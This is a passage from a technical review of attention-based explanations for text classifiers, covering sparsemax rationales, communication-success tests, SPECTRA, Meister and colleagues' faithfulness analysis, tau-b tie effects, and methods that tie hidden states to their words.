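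The comparison with erasure is less informative than it looks, because the erasure procedure also chooses words by attention. It erases the word with the highest attention weight, reruns the classifier and repeats. On IMDB, the words it chose overlapped by 85 per cent with those chosen by softmax attention.

Attention had its largest advantage in English–German translation, where the reader guesses the next German word from the German words before it and a few English words. Without any English words, the reader guessed correctly 22 per cent of the time. One English word chosen by gradient raised this to 35 per cent, and one chosen by softmax attention raised it to 63 per cent. Sparsemax did about as well as softmax, at 62 per cent.

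### Softmax and sparsemax under this measure

Sparsemax has the higher success rate on four of the five datasets, but Treviso and Martins warn that only explainers of the same classifier can be compared. A classifier that rated every review positive would have a success rate of 100 per cent with any message. In less extreme cases, a simple reader can more easily imitate a classifier that reacts to single words than one that is sensitive to word order. The lead of about one point on SST may therefore reflect a difference between the classifiers rather than better messages.

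The loss on AG News is equally hard to interpret. Sparsemax selected only about four words per article, while the softmax messages had ten. Random words give a success rate above 92 per cent on this dataset, which leaves little room for methods to differ.

One comparison within a single classifier does give evidence about the zeros. Treviso and Martins sent the reader either the few words that a sparse classifier weighted most heavily or all the words with non-zero weight. The next table shows the success rate for both, with the average number of non-zero-weight words in brackets.

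| Dataset | Sparsemax, top words | Sparsemax, full support | 1.5-entmax, top words | 1.5-entmax, full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 85.23 | 85.23 (2.6) | 85.23 | 83.96 (4.7) |
| IMDB | 93.34 | 93.24 (12.9) | 93.32 | 92.55 (28.2) |
| AG News | 95.92 | 95.92 (4.1) | 97.29 | 97.30 (5.7) |
| Yelp | 82.50 | 83.55 (23.9) | 82.20 | 81.38 (60.6) |
| SNLI | 82.89 | 82.04 (8.3) | 80.23 | 77.25 (13.0) |

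The full support does better in only two of the ten cases, one of them by 0.01 points, and worse in six. One review shows how extra words can hurt. The sparsemax classifier rated it positive, and the reader guessed this correctly from the top five words, which were "funniest", "worth", "great", "catchy" and "wrong". The full support also included "ruining" and "pointless", which the reviewer had used about other films, and with those words added the reader guessed "negative".

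Sparsemax's boundary between zero and non-zero weights is not an especially good place to cut off a message. Its advantage is that nobody has to choose a length. On SST, sparsemax messages averaged 2.6 words.

Sparse attention does better when the classifiers themselves are compared. On the four text classification datasets, the sparsemax classifier's accuracy was within 0.3 points of the softmax classifier's. Lei and colleagues' rationalizer lost more than four points on SST, IMDB and Yelp, while HardKuma lost about two on SST and less than one and a half on IMDB and Yelp. Someone who wants short selections without giving up accuracy has a good practical reason to prefer sparse attention.

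### People as readers

Treviso and Martins also replaced the linear reader with people. For each of two datasets, two annotators saw the selected words of 200 texts in shuffled order and guessed the label. The table shows the percentage of guesses that matched the classifier's prediction.

| Explainer | Words per message, IMDB | Success, IMDB | Words per message, SNLI | Success, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
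| Gradient | 5 | 73.50 | 4 | 65.75 |
| Softmax, top words | 5 | 89.25 | 4 | 72.00 |
| Sparsemax, top words | 5 | 89.00 | 4 | 68.25 |
| Sparsemax, full support | 12.8 | 87.75 | 8 | 72.25 |
| Lei and colleagues | 39.4 | 79.00 | 15.2 | 74.50 |
| HardKuma | 24.3 | 83.75 | 6.4 | 79.25 |

The gap between softmax and the full sparsemax support on IMDB is 6 of 400 judgements, which is too small to matter. Annotators could also mark a guess as unsure. On IMDB they did so for 23 per cent of the softmax messages and 10 per cent of the full sparsemax ones, but on SNLI they did so for 25 per cent of the softmax messages and 35 per cent of the full sparsemax ones. People can use sparse rationales about as well as the top softmax words and, for film reviews, much better than words chosen by gradient.

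None of this shows that the rationales are faithful. A person who sees "dull" will guess "negative" because of what the word means, whether or not the classifier relied on it. Treviso and Martins acknowledge this and describe communication success as a criterion for how *plausible* an explanation is.

### An explainer trained to succeed

If explanations are judged by how well a reader can predict the classifier's output from them, an explainer can also be trained for that purpose. Treviso and Martins trained an explainer and a linear reader together, using sparsemax to select words. They hoped to encourage faithfulness by adding a loss term that kept the explainer's hidden states close to the classifier's on average. On IMDB, people shown messages averaging 2.7 words matched the classifier 96.75 per cent of the time, well above the rate for any other method.

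The explainer and the reader could learn a code that conveys the prediction without explaining it. An explainer that is given the prediction could send "excellent" for every positive review and "bland" for every negative one, and the reader would always recover the prediction. To prevent this, Treviso and Martins banned very common words such as "the" from the messages and, by the end of training, gave the explainer the classifier's prediction only 20 per cent of the time.

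Treviso and Martins checked for codes by measuring the entropy of the words across all messages, which is low when the same few words recur. On the IMDB validation set, entropy was above 9 for every explainer except the jointly trained one, where it was 6.16 when the explainer never saw the prediction and 3.72 when it always did. The success rate rose from 93.04 to 99.92 per cent between those two settings. The highest success rate came with the most repetitive messages. They conclude that the success rate does not capture the quality of an explanation.

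On SNLI, the trained linear reader matched the classifier 93.5 per cent of the time, but people matched it only 58 per cent of the time, less often than with any other explainer. The linear reader had apparently learned to use words that meant little to people without the same training.

Later work still used imitation as a goal. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) tunes attention-based explanations so that a student model trained with them learns to simulate the original model more accurately. It also advises caution about judging explanations by simulability alone, especially where the judgement could affect society.

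### Controlling the length of a rationale

Sparsemax offers no direct control over how many words it selects or whether they are next to each other. Guerreiro and Martins designed SPECTRA to add both while keeping the exact gradients. A generator gives each word a score z_i, and SPECTRA turns the scores into a mask that multiplies the words before the predictor reads them. Apart from a reward for selecting neighbouring words, the mask maximises

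Σ_i m_i z_i − ½ Σ_i m_i², with each m_i between 0 and 1 and Σ_i m_i at most B

Sparsemax maximises the same expression, but its weights must sum to 1, whereas a budget B allows several words to have a mask value of 1. In "dull, slow film overall", with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.4 and no reward for neighbours, a budget of 1 gives the sparsemax weights, (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0), and a budget of 2 gives (1, 0.8, 0.2, 0). The budget limits the sum of the mask values, so more than B words can have nonzero values if some are fractional.

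Guerreiro and Martins trained each method with five random seeds. The table gives average F1 scores for the predictions on two datasets. For beer and hotel reviews, it also gives an F1 score for how well the selected words match human annotations. The ranges over the seeds are in brackets.

| Method | Prediction, SST | Prediction, IMDB | Match, beer | Match, hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues, top words | 0.76 (0.71–0.80) | 0.84 (0.72–0.88) | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) | 0.16 (0.12–0.30) |
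| Sparsemax | 0.82 (0.81–0.83) | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) | 0.17 (0.07–0.31) |
| SPECTRA | 0.80 (0.79–0.81) | 0.90 (0.89–0.90) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) |

Sparsemax predicted as well as SPECTRA and much more consistently than Lei and colleagues' method. HardKuma's predictions were also competitive, but its match with the beer annotations ranged from 0 to 0.90 depending on the random seed. On the hotel data, HardKuma had the best average match, at 0.52.

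Sparsemax matched the annotations less well than SPECTRA, partly because the annotators marked whole sentences and sparsemax picks out single words. On hotel reviews it kept only about 3 per cent of the text. Fusedmax, which favours contiguous spans, was more erratic, selecting from 14 per cent to all of the words on SST, depending on the seed.

Guerreiro and Martins also used SPECTRA to align the words of a premise with those of a hypothesis, and one result is a reason not to read too much into a selection. A model that has learned to rely on shared words will predict that "the actor praised the critic" follows from "the critic praised the actor". On test pairs designed to expose this reliance, their ordinary model was right 0.5 per cent of the time when the hypothesis did not follow. After training with 30,000 extra examples of this type, it was right 99.98 per cent of the time. Yet the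 two models' alignments looked similar. Guerreiro and Martins infer that the models differed in how they used the aligned words afterwards, which the alignments alone would not reveal.

*CREST* (2023) uses a sparse rationale to decide which parts of a text to rewrite so that the label changes, then trains a rationalizer to select corresponding words in the original and rewritten versions. It reports that the resulting rationales are more plausible and make the model's output easier to predict for both versions.

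### Faithful by construction

Treviso and Martins write that sparse attention matches the success rates of top-k attention "while producing, by construction, more faithful explanations". They take the phrase from DeYoung and colleagues, who applied it to models that extract a piece of the text and pass only that piece to the classifier. In such a model, an unselected word can affect the prediction only by influencing which other words the model selects. This influence matters, since the jointly trained explainer conveyed predictions through its choice of words.

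The sparse classifiers in *The Explanation Game* offer a weaker guarantee, because their LSTM processes the whole text before attention sets any weight to zero. The rationale correctly identifies which hidden states the classifier uses, but whether it also identifies the right words depends on how much the LSTM has mixed information across words.

Treviso and Martins did not measure whether sparse rationales are more faithful than softmax ones. They could have compared each against gradient and leave-one-out measures of importance, as Jain and Wallace had done for softmax. Clara Meister and colleagues later made this kind of comparison, and their results contradict the claim that sparse rationales are more faithful.

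## The case that sparsity does not make attention more faithful

A zero attention weight keeps one hidden state out of the prediction, but the word at that position can still affect the prediction through other hidden states. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) argue that earlier work inferred a small set of influential words from sparse weights without evidence for that inference. They think nobody should believe that sparse attention makes a model more interpretable "until we have concrete reasons to believe so".

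Suppose a classifier reads "not a dull film", gives "dull" all the attention and correctly predicts a positive review. Only the hidden state at "dull" reaches the output layer, so that state must also contain the negation. The rationale "dull" identifies the right hidden state but leaves out "not", which reversed its meaning.

Meister and colleagues looked for evidence of three ways sparse attention could still be useful. Each hidden state might mainly reflect its own word. Sparse attention might lead a model to depend on only a few words, which other methods could then find. Or sparse weights might at least rank the words better than softmax weights do.

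### The models and the importance measures

They used three of Jain and Wallace's datasets, all with two labels: IMDb film reviews, single sentences from SST, and the baseball and hockey posts from 20 Newsgroups. One encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, paired with additive attention, and the other was a two-layer Transformer with one attention head, paired with dot-product attention. With ordinary attention, the LSTM had an accuracy of 0.90 on IMDb, 0.91 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.82 on SST, and the Transformer had 0.89, 0.91 and 0.79.

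Meister and colleagues compared softmax with sparsemax and with sparsegen, whose weights become sparser as λ rises. Their gradient importance differs slightly from Jain and Wallace's. If e_i is the embedding vector of word i, then ∂ŷ/∂e_i is also a vector, and they take its length as a share of the total:

g_i = ‖∂ŷ/∂e_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂ŷ/∂e_k‖

Jain and Wallace's derivative equals the dot product of ∂ŷ/∂e_i with the word's embedding, so it can rank words differently from Meister and colleagues' gradient measure. For leave-one-out, Meister and colleagues also divide each word's effect on ŷ by the sum of these effects over all words.

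### How many words influence a hidden state

The same formula can measure a word's influence on a hidden state h_p, with the length of h_p in place of ŷ. This gives each word a share of the influence on h_p. To summarise how widely the influence spreads, Meister and colleagues compute a normalised entropy:

H̃ = −Σ_i g_i ln g_i / ln n

It is 0 if a single word has all the influence and 1 if all n words have the same influence. The table gives the averages.

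| Encoder | Weighting function | IMDb | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| LSTM | sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer | softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer | sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

For an IMDb review of average length (179 words), an entropy of 0.71 is what we would get if about 40 words had equal influence and the rest had none. For a 19-word SST sentence, an entropy of 0.93 corresponds to about 15 words. Meister and colleagues conclude that the relationship between words and hidden states is far from one-to-one.

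This is good evidence of mixing, but entropy does not show which word has the most influence. A hidden state in a 179-word review would also have an entropy of 0.71 if it got 42 per cent of its influence from its own word and the rest in equal shares from the other 178. Its own word would then have about 130 times as much influence as any other.

The results also don't show that sparsemax increases mixing. Its entropy is lower than softmax's in five of the six comparisons and only 0.01 higher in the other. Most of these differences are small compared with the standard deviations, which range from 0.05 to 0.12.

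### Whether the prediction depends on a few words

Meister and colleagues measured each word's share of the importance with gradients and with leave-one-out, and found that the entropy of these shares was high for all their models and settings. A model with sparse attention could still base its prediction on a few words even if its hidden states mix many, but those few words would then have most of the importance, and the entropy would be low.

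They also calculated how this entropy changes with λ, using gradient importance. The table gives the correlation between the two.

| Encoder | IMDb | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.935 | −0.675 | −0.866 |
| Transformer | −0.830 | −0.409 | −0.810 |

According to the accompanying text, these correlations imply that "entropy of feature importance increases as we raise the degree of sparsity". But the paper also states that a larger λ gives sparser weights, so a negative correlation with λ means that the entropy *falls* as attention becomes sparser. The preprint and the conference version have the same numbers and interpretation, and the conference's online record for Meister and colleagues lists no correction.

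If the printed numbers are right, models with sparser attention depend on somewhat fewer words, which would favour sparse attention. If the sentence is right, the minus signs are a mistake, and sparsity spreads importance over more words. Recalculating the correlations from the trained models would settle this. Whichever sign is correct, the entropy is high throughout, which is enough to show that no small set of words was decisive in these models by this measure.

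### Agreement with importance as attention becomes sparser

The remaining test repeats Jain and Wallace's comparison between attention weights and word importance. On IMDb, the correlation fell as λ rose. Meister and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that sparsity may make attention a less faithful explanation. Following Wiegreffe and Pinter, they add that the importance measures are not ground truth for how the model works, so a low correlation does not prove that attention fails as an explanation.

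The plot of this trend covers only IMDb. The appendix to the preprint of *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* gives average correlations for all three datasets, but only for softmax and sparsemax.

| Dataset | Encoder | Gradient, softmax | Gradient, sparsemax | Leave-one-out, softmax | Leave-one-out, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | LSTM | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| IMDb | Transformer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
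| 20 Newsgroups | LSTM | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Transformer | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| SST | LSTM | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| SST | Transformer | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Sparsemax lowers the correlation in seven of the twelve comparisons and raises it in five. The largest fall is 0.23, for the Transformer's gradients on IMDb, and the largest rise is 0.20, for the LSTM's gradients on SST. The only consistent pattern is that sparsemax lowers the correlation between the Transformer's attention and its gradients on all three datasets.

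The rise on SST may be partly due to an unusually low starting point. With a softmax LSTM, Jain and Wallace had reported 0.38 and 0.40 for the two labels, but Meister and colleagues found only 0.25. The difference could come from how Meister and colleagues measure gradients, or from chance variation between training runs, since they don't mention repeating runs with different random seeds. Sparsemax's 0.45 is still higher than all three figures, so there is no sign that sparsity made the LSTM's attention agree less with gradients on SST.

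### What ties do to the correlation

Part of the fall on IMDb may come from the statistic itself. Sparse attention leaves all the words with zero weight tied. Meister and colleagues used a version of Kendall's tau called tau-b, which allows for such ties:

tau-b = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / √((N − N₁)(N − N₂))

Here N = n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs, N₁ is the number of pairs tied in the first ranking, and N₂ is the number tied in the second. Tau-b can reach 1 only if both rankings have the same ties. Gradients and leave-one-out rarely give two words exactly the same importance, so attention usually has ties that they lack.

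The size of this effect follows from the definition of tau-b, although Meister and colleagues do not calculate it. Suppose that m of the n weights are zero and that there are no other ties. Then N₁ = m(m − 1)/2 and N₂ = 0. The best possible result is that all N − N₁ untied pairs are in the same order, which gives

maximum tau-b = (N − N₁) / √((N − N₁)N) = √(1 − m(m − 1)/(n(n − 1)))

Suppose the importance measure ranks the four words of "Dull, slow film overall" in the same order as their attention scores. At λ = −1, only "overall" has zero weight, so there are no ties and tau-b is 1. At λ = 0, "film" and "overall" both have zero weight, and tau-b is √(5/6), or 0.91. At λ = 0.7, only "dull" has any weight, and tau-b is √(1/2), or 0.71. The added ties lower the correlation even though attention never ranks a less important word above a more important one.

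In long texts, the limit is much lower. Meister and colleagues do not report how many words received non-zero weight, but Treviso and Martins found an average of about 13 per review for their own sparsemax classifier on IMDb. With 13 non-zero weights in a review of 179 words, m is 166, and

maximum tau-b = √(1 − (166 × 165)/(179 × 178)) ≈ 0.37

With 50 non-zero weights the limit would be 0.69, and with 5 it would be 0.24. Raising λ leaves fewer non-zero weights, which lowers the limit, so we should expect some downward trend no matter how well the remaining weights agree with importance.

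The limit of 0.37 is only a rough guide to these models, because the 13-word count comes from a different classifier and the limit varies from text to text. The Transformer's sparsemax correlation on IMDb is 0.44, so its attention must typically have covered more than 13 words. In a 179-word review, a tau-b of 0.44 requires at least 19. If the LSTM did select about 13 words, its sparsemax correlation of 0.31 is more than four fifths of the maximum of 0.37, whereas the maximum for the softmax correlation of 0.36 is 1.

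That does not make sparsemax more faithful than softmax. When sparsemax selects 13 words, about 97 per cent of the word pairs with unequal attention weights contain one selected word and one unselected word. These pairs may be easier to order correctly than pairs with nearly equal softmax weights.

A fairer comparison would give both functions the same number of ties. For each review, one could count the non-zero sparsemax weights, keep that many of the largest softmax weights and set the rest to zero, only for the tau-b calculation and without changing the softmax model. Without this comparison, the trend on IMDb is weak evidence that sparsity makes attention less faithful.

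Ties among the zero weights cannot explain the rise on SST, where the LSTM's correlation with gradients went from 0.25 to 0.45. Those ties probably lowered the maximum possible correlation. An SST sentence has 19 words on average, and with three non-zero weights the maximum would be 0.55.

### Why attention agrees with the importance of hidden states

Meister and colleagues also compared attention with the importance of hidden states. For the LSTM, the softmax correlations were between 0.77 and 0.80 with gradients and between 0.49 and 0.79 with leave-one-out. The sparsemax correlations were all between 0.97 and 0.99. They conclude that sparse attention may identify influential hidden states, even though it does not identify a small set of influential words.

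Almost all of this agreement follows from how the classifier works. In the classifier described at the start, ŷ = σ(θ · c) and c = Σ_i a_i h_i. If the weights stay fixed while h_i changes slightly, the gradient is

∂ŷ/∂h_i = ŷ(1 − ŷ) a_i θ

The factor ŷ(1 − ŷ) and the vector θ are the same at every position, so the length of the gradient is proportional to a_i. Dividing it by the sum of the lengths over all positions gives exactly a_i. Attention would therefore agree perfectly with this measure in any such classifier, including one with random weights.

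This argument predicts a correlation of 1 for softmax too, but the printed figures are lower. A likely reason is that Meister and colleagues let the attention weights change along with the hidden state. For softmax, the gradient then becomes

∂ŷ/∂h_i = ŷ(1 − ŷ) a_i [θ + (θ · h_i − θ · c) ∂z_i/∂h_i]

The weight a_i still multiplies everything, but the expression in square brackets varies from word to word, so the two rankings can differ.

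For sparsemax, the correlation stays close to 1 even then. A hidden state with zero weight has a gradient of exactly zero, and removing it also leaves the prediction unchanged. Attention and both importance measures are therefore zero for the same hidden states, so their ties now match.

The 179-word review with 13 non-zero weights has 2,236 untied pairs of hidden states. In 2,158 of them, one hidden state is in the support and the other is not, so both rankings automatically put them in the same order. The rankings can differ only on the other 78 pairs, which lie within the support. If the order within the support were completely reversed, tau-b would still be (2,158 − 78)/2,236, or 0.93. If that order were random, tau-b would average about 0.97, so a correlation of 0.98 is barely higher than the zeros alone would produce.

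The Transformer's results fit this explanation less well. Its correlation with leave-one-out for hidden states is between 0.15 and 0.25 under sparsemax, but it should be close to 1 if removing a hidden state with zero weight had no effect. Under softmax it is between 0.05 and 0.16, which on IMDb and SST is lower than the correlation for words. Meister and colleagues do not explain these results. Either removing a hidden state in their Transformer changed more than one term of the weighted average, or the attention weights they compared were not the ones that multiply these hidden states. Without knowing which, it is hard to interpret the Transformer's leave-one-out results for hidden states.

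### Whether sparsity makes the encoder mix more

Meister and colleagues suggest that their results arise because sparse attention leads the encoder to distribute information differently across the hidden states. When only a few positions can reach the output layer, training favors an encoder that moves useful information from the rest of the text to those positions. The selected hidden states would then represent many words, so a short rationale would be more misleading than a softmax heatmap. In "not a dull film", a softmax model can use the hidden state at "not" directly, whereas a model that attends only to "dull" has to move the negation there.

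They support this with an analogy to adversarial attention. In one version, they copied the parameters of a trained model, froze them and searched for attention weights far from the original ones. In the other, they trained a new model to have different attention weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had done. The attention weights were about equally far from the originals in both versions, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence between 0.57 and 0.67. The frozen models lost between 3 and 18 points of accuracy, but the retrained models lost at most 2.

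Meister and colleagues infer that the retrained encoders had moved information to the positions that now received attention. This is reasonable, since a frozen encoder cannot adapt to new attention weights. (The appendix attributes the redistribution to the frozen version instead, which looks like a slip.) They describe the frozen version as Jain and Wallace's method, but Jain and Wallace's search let each output change by at most 0.01 in classification. The large losses therefore come from Meister and colleagues' own version of the experiment.

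The experiment shows that an encoder can move information when training penalises attention to the original words. It does not show that sparsemax has the same effect, because the sparsemax objective does not push attention away from relevant words.

The entropies of the hidden states are a more direct test, and they were slightly lower under sparsemax in most comparisons. This counts against the suggestion, but not decisively, because the averages appear to cover all the hidden states in a text, including those with zero weight. If only 13 of 179 hidden states reach the output, those 13 could mix in many more words without raising the average much. A better test would compare the entropy of hidden states with zero and nonzero weight, but Meister and colleagues do not report that comparison.

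### Later work on the result

Meister and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and recommend further tests, including the rationale benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. They also note that Treviso and Martins found sparse attention helpful for communicating a model's decisions. The two findings are compatible because communication success measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

No published replication or reply seems to address the direction of the entropy trend or the effect of ties. A replication would need to report the number of non-zero weights in each text and train each model with several random seeds.

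Researchers have continued trying to make attention easier to read by making it sparse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes two recent projects that penalise the number of non-zero attention weights during training. One trained a model to predict how objects in a scene behave, and the other fine-tuned an existing language model. Neither replicates the 2021 experiments, because both use this penalty instead of replacing softmax with sparsemax or sparsegen.

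## Whether the hidden state at a word stands for that word

The two-word review "not good" raises the same problem as "not a dull film", and is short enough to calculate the effect of the negation. Suppose a classifier puts all its attention on "good", each hidden state is a single number, and the predicted probability that the review is positive is σ of the attention-weighted average of the states. The state at "good" is normally 2, but the encoder changes it to −2 when "not" comes before it. The state at "not" is 0. The prediction is then σ(−2) = 0.12, which correctly classifies the review as negative.

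Without "not", the state at "good" goes back to 2 and the output rises to 0.88. Without "good", only the state at "not" remains and the output is 0.50. The leave-one-out importance is therefore 0.76 for "not" and 0.38 for "good". So "not" matters most despite its zero weight, and a reader who saw the rationale "good" would guess the wrong label.

Removing only the hidden state at "not" leaves the output at 0.12, so attention would still pass the erasure test of Serrano and Smith. They described the test as the lowest standard attention might be expected to meet, because the hidden states "may themselves already have changed uninterpretably from the model's inputs".

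Softmax has the same problem. With weights of 0.9 on "good" and 0.1 on "not", the output is 0.14 and leave-one-out still ranks "not" first. But a softmax heatmap would at least shade "not" faintly, while a sparse rationale leaves it out.

Tutek and Šnajder accurately describe the weight on "good" as belonging to the word in its context. But the reader then needs to know which other words changed the meaning of "good", and the weights don't contain this information.

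We also can't forbid the encoder to mix words. Suppose each hidden state depends only on its own word, and let n, g and b be what "not", "good" and "bad" contribute to the score, where a positive score means a positive review. To classify the one-word reviews "good" and "bad" correctly, g must be positive and b negative. A weighted average of n and g can be negative only if n is negative, so "not good" requires a negative n. Likewise, "not bad" requires a positive n. Since n can't be both, the model can't classify all four reviews correctly with any attention weights, sparse or otherwise.

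On many datasets such cases are too rare to matter much, which is why Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder could classify texts about as well as their LSTM while its attention agreed better with the importance measures. Question answering needs the context, so a useful remedy has to limit the mixing without removing it. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network that processed each word separately answered 42 per cent of the simplest artificial questions correctly, compared with 99 per cent for an LSTM.

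### How much of a word its hidden state keeps

The entropies in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* showed that many words influence each hidden state, but not whether the word at that position has the most influence. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured this directly in the 12-layer version of BERT. BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 408 texts in the main experiment had 58 tokens on average.

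They first tested whether a token can still be identified from its hidden state. For each layer, they trained a linear map to recover the input vectors from the hidden states. They then found the input vector in the same text that was nearest to the map's output, and counted a success if it belonged to the right token. At the last layer, this worked for 93 per cent of tokens, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing.

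This result favours heatmaps, but a word can be identifiable from its hidden state even when other words dominate that state. If the state at "good" had a second entry that recorded the word, a linear map could identify "good" every time, but the first entry would still push the prediction towards negative.

Brunner and colleagues also measured each token's share of the influence on a hidden state, using the gradient formula that Meister and colleagues later applied. After the first layer, a token's median share of the influence on its own hidden state was 30.6 per cent. It fell to 14.4 per cent after the sixth layer and 10.7 per cent after the last.

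In a text of 58 tokens, a share of 10.7 per cent is still about seven times the average share of the other tokens. In the first three layers, the token at a position always had the largest share. By the sixth layer, another token had a larger share at 18 per cent of positions, and in the last two layers at 30 per cent. Most of the influence from other tokens came from close neighbours, although distant tokens gained influence in the later layers.

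A heatmap over BERT's last layer would thus usually mark the word with the largest single influence on the hidden state, but that word would account for only about a tenth of the total influence. These figures may overstate a word's influence on its hidden state in the classifiers from the attention dispute. BERT is trained partly to predict masked words from their context, which encourages it to preserve information about individual words, while training a network only to label reviews does not.

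### Making the hidden states less alike

Mohankumar and colleagues began with the similarity between hidden states. If all the states in a text point in nearly the same direction, any weighted average of them does too, so shuffling the attention weights hardly affects the prediction. They measured this with a quantity called conicity, where h̄ is the mean of the n hidden states:

conicity = (1/n) Σ_i cos(h_i, h̄)

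Conicity is 1 if all the states point in the same direction. For n states of equal length at right angles to one another, it is 1/√n, or about 0.24 for 17 words and 0.07 for 179. In ordinary LSTM classifiers with attention, Mohankumar and colleagues found average values between 0.43 and 0.77.

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways to lower conicity. The Orthogonal LSTM removes the part of each new hidden state that points in the same direction as the mean of the earlier ones. The Diversity LSTM leaves the network unchanged but adds λ times the conicity to the training loss, with λ between 0.1 and 0.5. The table compares the Diversity LSTM with an ordinary LSTM, whose value comes first in each cell. The last column is the Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradients, which they preferred to Kendall's tau because they considered it less noisy.

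| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Conicity | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.79 / 79.95 | 0.68 / 0.20 | 0.71 / 0.83 |
| IMDB | 89.49 / 88.54 | 0.69 / 0.08 | 0.80 / 0.89 |
| Diabetes | 92.31 / 91.99 | 0.61 / 0.08 | 0.65 / 0.76 |
| SNLI | 78.23 / 76.96 | 0.56 / 0.12 | 0.58 / 0.51 |
| Quora paraphrases | 78.74 / 78.40 | 0.59 / 0.04 | 0.19 / 0.58 |
| CNN question answering | 63.07 / 58.19 | 0.45 / 0.06 | 0.58 / 0.75 |

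Accuracy fell slightly on most of these tasks and by almost five points on CNN. Agreement with gradients rose on every dataset tested except SNLI. On several datasets, shuffling the weights now changed the output substantially, and erasing hidden states in order of attention changed the decision after far fewer erasures than before.

The shuffling result was to be expected, because low conicity means that the hidden states differ from one another, so different weights give different averages. The result is little evidence that each state represents its own word. Conicity does not depend on the order of the states, so if an encoder stored every word's information one position too far to the right, the conicity would be the same but the heatmap would be wrong throughout.

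The correlation with gradients is better evidence, because it concerns the input words. The attention on punctuation is also better evidence. In Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0 per cent of the tokens but received 28.6 per cent of the ordinary LSTM's attention, presumably because the states at those positions had collected information from the surrounding text. With the Diversity LSTM, punctuation's share of attention fell to 3.1 per cent on Yelp reviews and from 34.0 to 13.8 per cent on Amazon reviews.

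Annotators also judged that the Diversity LSTM's heatmap explained the prediction better in 72.3 per cent of the Yelp reviews and 62.2 per cent of the SNLI pairs. On SNLI, however, agreement with gradients, one of the usual tests of faithfulness, had gone down even though people found the heatmaps more plausible.

### Tying each state to its own word

Tutek and Šnajder put the blame on the training objective. A classifier gets no reward for remembering the word at each position, so its encoder is free to overwrite that word with whatever helps to predict the label. Their most direct remedy penalises the distance between each hidden state h_i and the embedding vector e_i of its word:

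(δ/n) Σ_i ‖h_i − e_i‖²

They call this tying, and δ sets its strength. If the embedding of "good" had the value 2, reversing the state to −2 would add 16 to the sum. Training would favour the reversal only if it improved the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Unlike conicity, this penalty depends on position, because it compares each state with the word in the same place.

They also trained the network to predict randomly masked words from the hidden states at their positions, alongside classification. Of two simpler variants, one adds the word's embedding to the hidden state and the other appends it as extra entries.

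To see what the hidden states contained, Tutek and Šnajder fed each one to the output layer on its own, as if it had all the attention. The table shows the average probability that the output layer then gave to the correctly predicted class, and how many percentage points of F1 the model lost when they shuffled the attention weights. All figures are for single-layer LSTMs with additive attention.

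| Dataset | F1, ordinary | F1, tied | Loss when shuffled, ordinary | Loss when shuffled, tied | Single position, ordinary | Single position, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 18.0 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 91.4 | 14.1 | 43.2 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 87.1 | 13.4 | 43.3 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

On AG News, a typical position in the ordinary model gives the right class a probability of 0.89 by itself. Many of these positions must hold words like "the" or "on", which cannot distinguish world news from business news, so their hidden states must contain information about the article's class. Moving attention from one such state to another therefore has little effect on the prediction. With tying, the average probability is much closer to 0.5, as it should be if most words are neutral, and F1 falls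 by no more than 1.2 points.

Keeping the word in the hidden state is not enough to make the state stand for that word. Tutek and Šnajder estimated the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states, which measures how much information one carries about the other. For frequent words in SST, adding the embedding raised the estimate from 2.3 to 5.1, slightly above the 4.9 from tying. But appending the embedding, which they report gave results comparable to adding it, left the loss from shuffling at 4.7 points, about the same as for the ordinary model. The hidden state still held other information, which the output layer could go on using. The same may be true of BERT's hidden states, which remain identifiable despite heavy mixing.

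Adding layers weakens the benefit in some cases. With three LSTM layers, shuffling lowered the ordinary SST model's score by only 0.7 points and the tied model's by 13.9. On IMDB, the tied model's drop shrank from 43.3 points with one layer to 21.3 with three. Tutek and Šnajder call these results far from conclusive, and results for the masked-word models sometimes went in the opposite direction.

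They do not claim that their methods make attention a sufficient explanation. Their experiments show that after tying, the attention weights matter more to the output and the hidden states keep more information about their words. However, they did not compare the weights with leave-one-out or gradient measures of word importance. A tied model can still reverse the meaning of "good" in its hidden state after "not" whenever the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty.

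### Passing on only the selected words

Select-then-predict models avoid the question because their predictor receives only the selected words, which it can mix freely. If it receives only "good" from the review "not good", it cannot detect the negation and will probably predict the wrong label. The omission then shows up as an error rather than going unnoticed behind a correct prediction.

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, proposed a simple version called FRESH. Jain and Wallace wrote it together with Wiegreffe and Pinter, their opponents in the dispute of the year before. Lei and colleagues' rationalizer had to sample masks during training, and FRESH replaces this with three steps:

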